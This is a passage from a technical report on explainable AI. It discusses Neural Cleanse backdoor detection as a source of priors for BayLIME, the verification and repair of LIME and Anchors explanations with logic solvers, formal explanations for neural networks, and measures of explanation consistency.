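### A planted right answer

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues define a *backdoor* as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that causes unexpected behaviour only when a specific *trigger* appears in the input. An attacker might stamp a small white square on some of the training pictures and change their labels to one chosen class. In one test, a network trained this way to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign put 97.4% of stamped pictures into the chosen class. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96.5%, against 96.8%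 for a clean network, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the backdoor.

Whoever stamps a backdoor trigger on a picture knows which pixels caused the prediction, which isn't known for an ordinary photo. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used this knowledge to grade seven explainers on 36 backdoored networks, and only one could highlight a whole trigger. In one example, a yellow square made a network classify a harvester as a tench, a fish, but the heat map highlighted the hay.

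The main score is *intersection over union*, which divides the area shared by the trigger and the highlighted region by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. If each covers 16 pixels and they share 8, the score is 8/24, or 0.33.

The trigger is a slightly uncertain standard for judging explanations. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the 2020 test doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. A network may also learn only part of the trigger. In a face-recognition network with a 576-pixel trigger, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of about 171 pixels that worked at least as well. An explanation that highlighted only those pixels could be entirely faithful to the network and still score no more than 0.30.

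### How Neural Cleanse searches

Changing a picture of any traffic sign so that a network mistakes it for a stop sign normally takes a large alteration. If "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts in three steps:

1. It picks a class and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network put pictures from all the other classes into it.
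2. It repeats the search for every class.
3. It compares the sizes of the patterns and flags any that are unusually small.

For a suspected class $t$, the search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\bigl(t, f(x')\bigr) + \eta\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $x'$ is a clean picture $x$ with the pattern added, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from class $t$. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, showing how much of that pixel the pattern replaces, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is their sum. The tool adjusts $\eta$ during the search to keep the pattern small while still fooling the network on more than 99% of the pictures.

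The search uses gradients, so it needs access to the network's internals as well as a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. With a prior from this search, as with one from Grad-CAM, BayLIME is no longer a purely black-box method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a defender can also reconstruct triggers by querying the model.

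The tool identifies unusually small patterns by calculating an *anomaly index*, which is the distance between a pattern's size and the median size, divided by a robust measure of spread. In one scan of an infected traffic-sign network, the median was 64.5, the spread was 13.2 and the smallest pattern measured 16.1. That pattern's index was (64.5 − 16.1)/13.2, or about 3.7, well above the threshold of 2.

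Wang and colleagues tested six infected networks and their clean counterparts. Every infected network had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The tool also wrongly flagged some uninfected classes, including 23 in one face-recognition network.

### Evidence, not proof

Zhao and colleagues describe the detector as a "verification and validation" method, an engineering label that covers very different kinds of knowledge. *Formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, for example that no change to a certain 4 × 4 patch can alter how the model classifies a given picture. Testing runs the model on a limited number of inputs, and detection looks for signs of a fault. Testing and detection can produce evidence, but they do not establish how the model behaves on untried inputs.

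Neural Cleanse is a backdoor detector whose search can settle on a pattern that isn't the smallest possible, and whose threshold for flagging a pattern is a statistical rule of thumb. A flagged pattern makes the network misclassify the pictures used in the search, but that doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, or that a planted trigger has the same shape or position. If the tool flags nothing, the network may still have a backdoor.

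Because a backdoor detector's finding is uncertain, it is a reasonable candidate for a prior, which new samples can override. Proved facts, such as those logic solvers can establish about some explanations, should stay fixed regardless of new samples.

### From a recovered pattern to a prior mean

Because Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that works, the result may cover only part of the trigger or lie just beside it. Using it directly would give zero importance to every pixel outside it. Zhao and colleagues therefore spread it into a heat map with a *radial basis function*, whose value depends only on distance. A common form is

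$$h_j = \exp\left(-\frac{D_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D_j$ is the distance from pixel $j$ to the recovered pattern and $\sigma$ sets how far the heat spreads. They then average the map over LIME's features and rescale it to LIME's coefficients, as they did with Grad-CAM.

Spreading the pattern helps only if the pattern is compact and roughly in the right place. The 2021 overview reports that Neural Cleanse's reconstructions of some local triggers are scattered and much too large. A heat map made from such a pattern would cover most of the picture and barely distinguish between regions.

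For these experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced LIME's usual irregular superpixels with small squares because backdoor triggers are often square. The squares were one pixel wide for one network and two pixels wide for the other. Plain LIME also used these squares, so it too benefited from outside knowledge about backdoors.

Small squares also make it hard for LIME to find a trigger. A 32 × 32-pixel image, the size Wang and colleagues used for traffic signs, has 1,024 one-pixel features. If each pixel has an even chance of being hidden, a complete 16-pixel trigger appears in only one sample in 65,536 on average, so LIME can find the trigger only if parts of it affect the output on their own.

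### Results on 500 traffic signs

The experiment used two infected networks. BadNet learned its backdoor from training pictures stamped with a trigger. In TrojanAttack, the attacker designed the trigger to activate particular neurons. All 500 pictures contained a trigger, and LIME and BayLIME each highlighted as many pixels as the real trigger had.

Overlap can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one, so Zhao and colleagues added a second measure, the *average minimum distance*. This is the distance from the centre of each highlighted square to the nearest point of the trigger, averaged over the squares and divided by the picture's diagonal, so lower scores are better.

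| Network and measure | Detector alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| TrojanAttack, overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| BadNet, distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME had the best overlap on both networks, but the gains over LIME were tiny. When the highlighted region and the trigger are the same size, an overlap score of $u$ means that the region covers a share $2u/(1+u)$ of the trigger. On BadNet, that share rose from about 56% with LIME to 58% with BayLIME, a gain of about a third of a pixel for a 16-pixel trigger. On TrojanAttack, it rose from about 75% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages, so it is unclear how reliably such small gains would recur.

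The improvement in distance was larger, at 16% on BadNet and 32% on TrojanAttack. On a 32 × 32 picture, BadNet's scores correspond to average distances of 5.3 pixels for the detector, 9.3 for LIME and 7.8 for BayLIME. LIME's average counts correctly placed pixels as zero, so the misplaced ones must have been about 21 pixels away on average, roughly as far as randomly scattered pixels would be from a small trigger in a corner. With the prior, that distance falls to about 18. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing a few pixels far from the trigger.

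The detector alone did best on distance because its pattern was compact and close to the trigger. On BadNet the pattern was close to the trigger but didn't touch it, so the overlap was zero. The detector's pattern would be more useful than either explanation to someone who only needs to know which corner of the picture to inspect, but BayLIME would be better for finding which pixels mattered.

### How a prior that misses the trigger can help

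Suppose the recovered pattern lies two pixels from the real trigger, and LIME has too few samples and gives a distant, irrelevant pixel the highest coefficient. The table uses the radial basis function above with $\sigma = 3$, rescaled so its peak matches LIME's largest coefficient.

| Pixel | LIME's coefficient | Prior mean | Blend, prior weight 0.3 | Blend, prior weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
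| In the recovered pattern only | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| In the real trigger | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 20 pixels away from the pattern | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

At a prior weight of 0.3, the trigger pixel moves into first place. Its prior mean is lower than LIME's coefficient, but the prior reduces the distant pixel's coefficient far more. The pixel in the recovered pattern does not rank first, because hiding it in the samples had almost no effect on the network. At a prior weight of 0.8, the prior outweighs the samples and that pixel ranks first, so the explanation repeats the detector's mistake.

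### Does the number of classes measure reliability?

Zhao and colleagues set the prior precision $\lambda$ to the number of pattern sizes the detector compares, one per class, or 43 for these traffic signs. This fits their interpretation of $\lambda$ as the number of earlier samples, but only one of the 43 patterns goes into the prior mean. The other 42 help to show that this pattern's size is unusual, but provide no evidence about where the trigger is.

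The same rule would give a precision of 10 to a network that recognises handwritten digits and 1,283 to the face-recognition network with the 23 false positives. It gave both traffic-sign networks a precision of 43, even though the recovered pattern was about eleven times further from the trigger on BadNet than on TrojanAttack.

The type of backdoor doesn't predict the accuracy of the recovered pattern either. When Wang and colleagues planted backdoors by stamping triggers on training pictures, the recovered patterns appeared in the right place. On their two TrojanAttack networks, the patterns appeared elsewhere in the picture. Zhao and colleagues found nearly the reverse.

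The anomaly index would be a better guide to whether a backdoor exists, but it too measures size instead of position. Checking how reliably the recovered pattern fools the network doesn't help either, because the misplaced patterns fooled it very well. A more direct method would be to plant known triggers in several similar networks, scan them, and set $\lambda$ from the measured error of the heat maps, as with Grad-CAM. This requires training extra networks, so it makes sense only for someone who expects to scan many models of the same kind.

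### One scan for many explanations

Grad-CAM makes a new heat map for every picture, while a backdoor scan examines the network once. Scanning all 43 traffic-sign classes takes about ten minutes, or 1.2 seconds per picture when spread over 500 explanations. Scan time grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues took 5.2 hours to scan a network with 1,283 classes, and cut this to 1.3 hours by running the full search on only the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

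Scanning other kinds of model can take much longer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives an average of 50 hours per object-detection model for several older scanners, including Neural Cleanse. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds. If only a few explanations are needed, spending the scanning time on more LIME samples could easily be the better choice.

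Reusing one scan also means reusing the trigger location it found. If the trigger is a sticker that can appear anywhere on a road sign, a heat map fixed to one corner will often point to the wrong place. A clean picture has no trigger, so the same prior would make an irrelevant corner look important. The experiment can't show how much harm this does, because every picture in it contained a trigger.

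A user could reduce the risk by applying the prior only to predictions of the flagged class, and only after covering the area around the recovered pattern and querying the model again. If the prediction stays the same, there is little reason to use the prior for that picture. The covered area should be large, since BadNet's recovered pattern missed the trigger completely.

Detectors can also miss backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that trigger-reconstruction methods struggle when a trigger is complex or resembles ordinary data. When a detector misses a backdoor, the user has no prior and gets an ordinary LIME explanation, and may be too confident that the network is clean.

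Even a perfect scan covers only one type of fault. It does not show which parts of an unstamped sign the network uses, or whether the network confuses two speed limits in poor light. But it may find weaknesses that nobody planted, such as the "natural" Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe. These are shortcuts that a network learns from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. If such a shortcut drives a prediction, it belongs in the explanation whether or not an attacker put it there.

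## Logic solvers that check and repair explanations

A logic solver, unlike a backdoor detector, can prove that an explanation holds for every possible input, or find an input for which it fails. Unlike in BayLIME, the quick explanation from LIME or Anchors serves as the prior, which the solver then checks and repairs.

### Sufficient explanations, defined exactly

Take an input with feature values $v_1, \dots, v_d$ that a model $f$ puts in class $c$. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

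$$\forall x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = c$$

where $x$ ranges over all possible inputs. The set of all features always passes this test, but it explains nothing. The useful sets are the *minimal* ones, which stop being sufficient if any single feature is removed. Logicians call a minimal sufficient explanation an *abductive explanation*.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 for the six inputs 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and 0 for the other ten. The input to explain is 0011, so the prediction is 0. One way to find a minimal explanation is to fix all four features and then try to free them one at a time.

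| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Input with output 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | free it |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0111 | keep it |
| 3 | 2, 4 | none | free it |
| 4 | 2 | 1010 | keep it |

The result is features 2 and 4, since the output is 0 whenever feature 2 is 0 and feature 4 is 1. One pass is enough because freeing more features never rules out a counterexample, so a feature that had to stay at one step still has to stay later.

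Going through the features in the opposite order gives features 1 and 2 instead, which is also correct. A minimal explanation is not always the smallest possible, and finding the smallest is much harder.

### How a solver looks for a counterexample

A person can check 16 inputs by hand, but the number doubles with every added yes/no feature. A solver avoids listing them by treating the model as a formula. It looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies three conditions: the features in $S$ have their original values, the scores are those the model computes for that input, and some other class gets the highest score. If the solver proves that none exists, the explanation is sufficient.

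Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, wrote such a formula for boosted trees. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf becomes an if-then rule, and each class's score is the sum of the values its trees return. Their toy model sorts animals into seven classes, with one small tree per class. In one of its rules, if an animal gives milk, its mammal score is 0.3615.

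The solver therefore needs every split and every leaf value in the model. Someone who can only query the model as a black box can't use the method.

One way around this is to explain a stand-in model. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, describes Asteryx, which queries the black box on inputs near the one being explained, fits a random forest to the outputs and computes exact explanations of the forest. These explanations are proven only for the forest and, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME*, may not hold for the original model.

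### Checking, repairing and shrinking

Ignatiev and colleagues built XPlainer, a tool that takes an explanation from LIME or Anchors and first checks it with a single solver call. In the animal example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the explanation isn't sufficient.

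XPlainer then repairs the explanation. It starts from the viper's full description and tries to free one feature at a time, leaving the features Anchors chose until last. By then the solver has freed every other feature it can, so the features from Anchors are more likely to stay. The repaired explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

The explanation omits hair and teeth because the model never uses them. It also omits venom, although venom is the only feature in the reptile tree. With the other six features fixed, "reptile" has the highest score whether or not the animal is venomous.

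If the original explanation passes the check, XPlainer tries to shrink it by freeing its features one at a time. For an input with 15 features, shrinking a valid three-feature explanation takes three solver calls after the check, compared with 15 when starting from the whole input. Repairing a wrong explanation still requires testing every feature, so starting from one saves no solver calls. It only affects which of the possible minimal explanations XPlainer returns.

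A bad prior is less dangerous here than in BayLIME, where a wrong prior mean directly affects the coefficients. A wrong Anchors explanation wastes a solver call and may lead to a longer answer, but the solver still proves that answer correct.

### How often the quick explanations failed

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, and checked the explanations of every distinct input. LIME scores features instead of returning a set of them, so they told it to select as many features as there were in a minimal explanation that XPlainer had found.

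| Dataset (features) | LIME, not sufficient | Anchors, not sufficient | Mean size, Anchors | Mean size after XPlainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These percentages are high partly because a single counterexample anywhere in the input space fails an explanation, even one that describes a person who could not exist. Rules about the data, which a later section covers, can exclude such people. Anchors' rules only have to hold in most samples, and LIME doesn't aim for sufficiency. The table shows how often a reader would be wrong to treat these explanations as guarantees, which is an easy mistake with a rule like "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins".

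The repaired explanations are longer, especially for German credit, where the average rises from about two features to nine. Anchors' rules were short partly because they left out features that the prediction depended on.

A good starting explanation could save work mainly on the lending data, where 97% of Anchors' explanations were already sufficient and minimal. On the recidivism data, only 0.6% were sufficient, so XPlainer had to repair nearly all of them.

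Checking took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, and repair between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds. The German credit dataset was the slowest on both, and finding the smallest explanation there took 63 seconds. LIME took 0.28 to 0.64 seconds. Solvers have improved since, and Iser reports that exact explainers for tree ensembles now run faster than Anchors. For these models, there is little reason to start from a quick explanation to save time, but checking one is still useful when somebody has already relied on it.

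### Proofs for neural networks

Neural networks are much harder for solvers, and most work on them lets the free features move only a small distance from their original values. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds explanations of this kind with a *verifier*, a solver specialised for neural networks. Its explanation of a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because white pixels in those places could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, in which changing that pixel along with the free pixels alters the prediction.

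The permitted distance, or radius, affects the explanation much as the kernel width does in LIME. If the radius is so small that no change within it alters the prediction, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) found that the average explanation for one handwritten-digit network grew from 59 of the 784 pixels to 219 as the radius increased from 0.007 to 0.012.

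The standard method needs a proof for each pixel, and each proof can take time exponential in the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues save time by first running the proof on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof also holds for the original network.

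They illustrate this with a simplified network that has three input features and predicts class 2.

| Features fixed | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 only | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 only | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

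In the third row the ranges overlap, which could mean that feature 3 isn't sufficient or just that the merging was too coarse. The method looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature under test stays in the explanation. If not, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This process, called *abstraction-refinement*, starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step.

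The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The size columns show how many pixels were left in the explanation at time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, respectively.

| Dataset (pixels) | Time, original network | Time, abstraction-refinement | Size at limit, original network | Size at limit, abstraction-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
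| MNIST (784) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The traffic-sign explanations still took almost three hours each, and the average explanation at the time limit covered more than a fifth of the picture on every dataset.

Bassan and colleagues also checked Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient sets without proving that they are sufficient. Anchors' explanations were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs, compared with 22%, 0% and 6% for SIS. Anchors took about a second or less per picture, while SIS took 323 seconds per digit, which was longer than the proof took.

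The check was more lenient than in the 2019 study, because pixel values could change by only 0.01 (0.001 for CIFAR-10). Even so, at least three-quarters of the explanations failed. These failures are compatible with Anchors' own estimates of how often its rules hold, because harmful combinations of tiny changes can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, whereas a verifier searches for them directly.

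### Attributions that tell the verifier where to start

The order in which features are tested determines which minimal explanation is found, and so affects its size. Testing the least important features first tends to give small explanations, since the verifier can free many of them before it reaches the important ones. Wu and colleagues ranked pixels by how sensitive the output was to each one, and this order almost always gave smaller explanations than random orders.

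An attribution from another explainer can supply the order too. Bassan and colleagues compared three orders on the digits:

| Order of testing | Mean explanation size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (pixel by pixel) | 231 | 98 s |
| Shapley values | 176 | 93 s |
| Sensitivity | 153 | 90 s |

Shapley values made the explanations 24% smaller than the plain order did, but the simpler sensitivity ranking did better. The standard deviations were around 150 pixels, so the gains varied greatly from picture to picture.

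Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, since a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to find. The circularity does little harm, because an order based on a poor attribution makes the explanation longer but can't make it false. This is one of the safest ways to use another explainer's output, and it needs no prior precision.

Some verifiers compute their own order for testing pixels. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which ranks pixels by bound propagation, a quick calculation of the range the output can take when a pixel varies. It also uses binary search to test many pixels at once. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, rank pixels by the lead the predicted class is guaranteed to keep over the closest competing class.

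On a traffic-sign network with 20 hidden neurons, the original VeriX order gave explanations of 737 pixels on average, while the VeriX+ order and the two versions of De Palma and colleagues' order gave 352 to 357. No order gave the smallest explanations on every network. On De Palma and colleagues' largest digit network, the VeriX+ order gave 429 pixels, while the two versions of their order gave 457 and 552.

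FAME, the 2026 method by Boumazouza and colleagues, mostly avoids processing pixels in a fixed order. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead, then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping the sum of their limits below the guaranteed lead. If that lead is 1.0 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the method can free the first two together, because their limits add up to only 0.8. Each of the three would pass a test on its own, but freeing all of them could reduce the lead by as much as 1.4 and change the prediction.

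They compared VeriX+ alone with VeriX+ started from FAME's result. Starting from FAME's result gave smaller explanations on three of four networks, for example 114 pixels instead of 160 on a convolutional digit network. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, the explanations were slightly larger (333 pixels against 313) but took 9 seconds instead of 56. Here too, a slower solver starts from an approximate explanation, but FAME's explanation is already proved sufficient, so the solver only has to shrink it.

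### How large a model can be

De Palma and colleagues put the limit for truly minimal explanations at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs (neurons that replace negative values with zero). On larger networks, the verifier runs out of time on some pixels. The standard method keeps those pixels in the explanation to be safe, so a reader can't tell an important pixel from one the verifier couldn't resolve.

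They therefore divide the explanation into pixels with a known counterexample and pixels that are *unknown*. They let the unknown pixels vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. The table shows results on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, at 60 seconds per test.

| Dataset and method | Explanation size | With a counterexample | Unknown | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
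| MNIST, standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST, with unknowns free | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, with unknowns free | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The standard method found no counterexample after hours. The new version is faster and more informative, although each figure is an average over only three pictures. A counterexample may also depend on changes to unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that its pixel belongs in a minimal explanation. An explanation that covers 457 of 784 pixels is also hard to use, even if it has been proved.

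These networks were also unusually easy to verify, because their developers had trained them to withstand small changes. Boumazouza and colleagues report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10, but note that the bounds get looser as networks get deeper.

Another approach is to design models that make proofs easier. A *neural additive model* runs a small network on each feature and adds up the results, so a verifier can work on one small network at a time. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verification queries from one per feature to roughly the logarithm of the number of features, or about ten for 1,000 features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) extends exact explanations to additive models that include interactions between features. According to both papers,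 verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Proofs of this kind are still far from feasible for large language models.

### From proof to prior

The reverse would be to prove something about a model and use it to improve a sampled explanation. The closest published method is EVA, from Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. It uses proved bounds in place of samples. For a set of permitted changes $B$, a verifier calculates an upper limit $A(B)$ on how far any other class could overtake the predicted one. The importance of a group of pixels $u$ is the drop in that limit when those pixels have to stay fixed:

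$$\text{importance}(u) = A(B) - A(B_u)$$

Suppose that the limit for a photo of a dog is 0.8 when every pixel can vary, −0.1 when the head is fixed and 0.7 when the grass is fixed. The head scores 0.9 and the grass 0.1, because those are the amounts by which fixing them lowers the limit. The negative limit also proves that the head is a sufficient explanation within that radius. Fel and colleagues point out that LIME would need more than $10^{19}$ samples to try every combination of 64 superpixels, whereas the bounds cover all the permitted changes at once. But the scores compare upper limits, which may be far above the values the network can reach.

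EVA doesn't pass its bounds to a sampled surrogate. A brief search found no published system that does, so the rest of this section is this report's own analysis. It assumes that the explainer samples features independently and uses LIME's exponential kernel with straight-line distance. Under these assumptions, and with enough samples, the coefficient of a feature that is either kept or hidden is an average of the changes in output that the feature causes.

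| Proved fact, for every setting of the other features | Consequence for the coefficient |
|---|---|
| The score never falls when the feature's value rises | It can't be negative |
| The feature never affects the score | It is zero |
| Hiding the feature lowers the score by between $a$ and $b$ | It lies between $a$ and $b$ |
| The feature never changes the predicted class | It need not be zero |

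The rule about rising values applies when the surrogate uses the feature's actual value. If the surrogate only records whether the explainer kept or replaced the value, the sign depends on whether the original value was higher or lower than its replacement.

When a coefficient's sign has been proved, the explainer should enforce it as a hard limit instead of using it to set a prior mean. In the worked example for BayLIME, 100 samples gave an estimate with a variance of 0.02. If the true coefficient is zero and a proof rules out negative values, replacing negative estimates with zero halves the mean squared error to 0.01. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the error only falls to about 0.017, because few estimates are negative. The constraint therefore helps most with weak features, whose signs are most likely to flip between runs. It also pushes their estimates up slightly, to an average of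 0.06 when the true coefficient is zero. With several features, the explainer should refit all the coefficients under the constraint, because changing one can affect the best values of the others.

A proof that the model ignores a feature can also save queries, because the explainer can leave that feature out of the surrogate. In the animal model, this would remove ten of the 17 features, including hair and teeth, which led Anchors to a wrong explanation.

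The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a bank's model approves loans with a score above 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.9. A verifier proves that the applicant's years at their current address can never change the decision. Hiding that feature could still lower the score to 0.6, giving the feature a coefficient of 0.3. If an explainer treated the proof as a prior mean of zero, with the prior weight of 0.286 from the earlier example, it would wrongly shrink the coefficient to 0.21.

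You can't infer a feature's coefficient, such as its Shapley value, from whether it appears in a minimal explanation. In Marques-Silva's four-feature model, feature 3 is in no minimal explanation of the input 0011 but has a Shapley value of 0.083, while feature 4 is in one and has a Shapley value of zero. Shapley values average over inputs in which other features have changed too, and feature 3 decides the output for some of those inputs. For example, the model outputs 1 for 1010 and 0 for 1000, which differ only in feature 3.

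For the same reason, a proof about changing one feature alone isn't enough. In the earlier example of a contract with two clauses that both name Illinois law, a verifier could prove that hiding either clause alone has no effect. LIME would still correctly give each clause a coefficient of 0.4, because some of its samples hide both.

The proof must also cover the inputs that the explainer samples. A fact proved for pixel changes of up to 0.01 can't constrain a LIME explanation built from samples with whole patches painted grey. If many samples clearly contradict a proved constraint, the cause is probably a mistake, such as a formula that doesn't match the deployed model or samples from outside the proved region.

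Anyone who can prove such facts already has full access to the model and may have little need for LIME. Outsiders who can only send queries would benefit most from them. A company could prove that a higher income never lowers its model's credit scores, and publish that fact while keeping the model secret. Outside auditors could then use it as a constraint in every explanation, if they had reason to believe the proof was for the model the company actually runs.

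## Averages of earlier explanations as a prior

Someone who can only query a model may already have explanations for other inputs. If a bank has explained a thousand loan decisions with LIME, it can use the explanations for similar applicants as a first guess at the next explanation. Earlier explanations are the third source of prior knowledge that Zhao and colleagues tried with BayLIME.

The prior mean for each feature is its average LIME attribution over a set of similar inputs, and the prior precision $\lambda$ is the number of inputs in the set. The noise precision $\alpha$ is either estimated from the new samples or based on earlier fits for similar inputs. Twenty similar houses with an average coefficient of 0.6 for floor area would give the prior in the earlier worked example, with a mean of 0.6 and a $\lambda$ of 20.

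Averaging earlier explanations takes almost no extra computation if they already exist. If they don't, explaining 20 neighbours with 1,000 samples each takes 20,000 queries, far more than the new explanation would need on its own. The method also suits tables better than images, because a column means the same thing in every row, while a superpixel in one photo has no natural counterpart in another.

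The stored explanations should come from the same model and the same version of the features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands, shifts SHAP attributions even if nobody retrains the model.

### Measuring agreement between runs

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues used *Kendall's W*, which shows how well several rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no common order. For $q$ runs and $d$ features without ties,

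$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (T_j - \bar T)^2}{q^2(d^3-d)}$$

where $T_j$ is the sum of feature $j$'s ranks over all the runs and $\bar T = q(d+1)/2$ is the average of those sums. If the runs agree, some features collect very low sums and others very high ones, so the sums spread out.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three runs and four features, ranked by the absolute size of their coefficients:

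| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The average sum is 7.5 and the squared deviations add up to 41, so $W = 12 \times 41/540 = 0.91$. Random rankings from $q$ runs would give a $W of about $1/q$ on average, as *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes. That is 0.33 for three runs and 0.005 for 200.

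Features 3 and 4 have coefficients of about 0.01, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 for the other two, so their swap hardly matters to a reader. If features 1 and 2 had swapped instead, $W$ would have been the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which weights the variation in each feature's rank by its importance. It gives 0.005 for the harmless swap and would give about 0.2 for the serious one. Neither measure detects a change in a coefficient's sign.

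### Measuring sensitivity to the kernel width

For the kernel, Zhao and colleagues compare the explanations that two different widths produce. If $\beta(\sigma)$ is the list of coefficients at width $\sigma$, their measure is

$$R = \operatorname{median}\;\frac{\lVert \beta(\sigma_1)-\beta(\sigma_2)\rVert}{|\sigma_1-\sigma_2|}$$

over random pairs of widths within a plausible range. Suppose that the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.10 at a width of 0.5, and 0.31 and 0.22 at a width of 1. The two lists are 0.15 apart, so the ratio for this pair is 0.3. A lower $R$ means that the choice of width matters less.

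The largest ratio would describe the worst case, but it is very hard to compute for a complicated model. The median is easier to estimate, though it can miss a feature that changes sign within a narrow range of widths.

### The house-price and kernel tests

The house-price test used 200 repeated explanations and took the prior mean from earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. This informative prior raised $W$, most clearly when there were few samples, whereas BayLIME with a zero-centred prior did no better than LIME.

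The size of the gain depended on the ratio $\lambda/\alpha$, as the update formula predicts. When Zhao and colleagues fixed both values, two pairs with a ratio of 20 gave nearly the same curve, and a ratio of 200 gave higher consistency.

The kernel test compared eight explainers, including LIME and several settings of BayLIME, on 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths. Each explanation used many samples, such as 1,000, to keep sampling noise low. LIME and BayLIME without outside knowledge were about equally sensitive to the width, while BayLIME with an informative prior was clearly less sensitive.

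Much of that improvement would occur with any prior mean. If the prior has a fixed weight $w$, changing the kernel affects only the remaining $1-w$ of the explanation, so $R$ falls by the fraction $w$. But the weight can change with the kernel. In the earlier worked example, narrowing the kernel raised the weight and moved the blend from 0.314 to 0.52. A prior that conflicts with the samples can therefore make an explanation more sensitive to the kernel.

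Neither test measured fidelity. Zhao and colleagues ran their fidelity tests only with the Grad-CAM and backdoor priors, so it is still unknown whether averaging similar explanations makes a new explanation more accurate.

### Why consistency can fall before it rises

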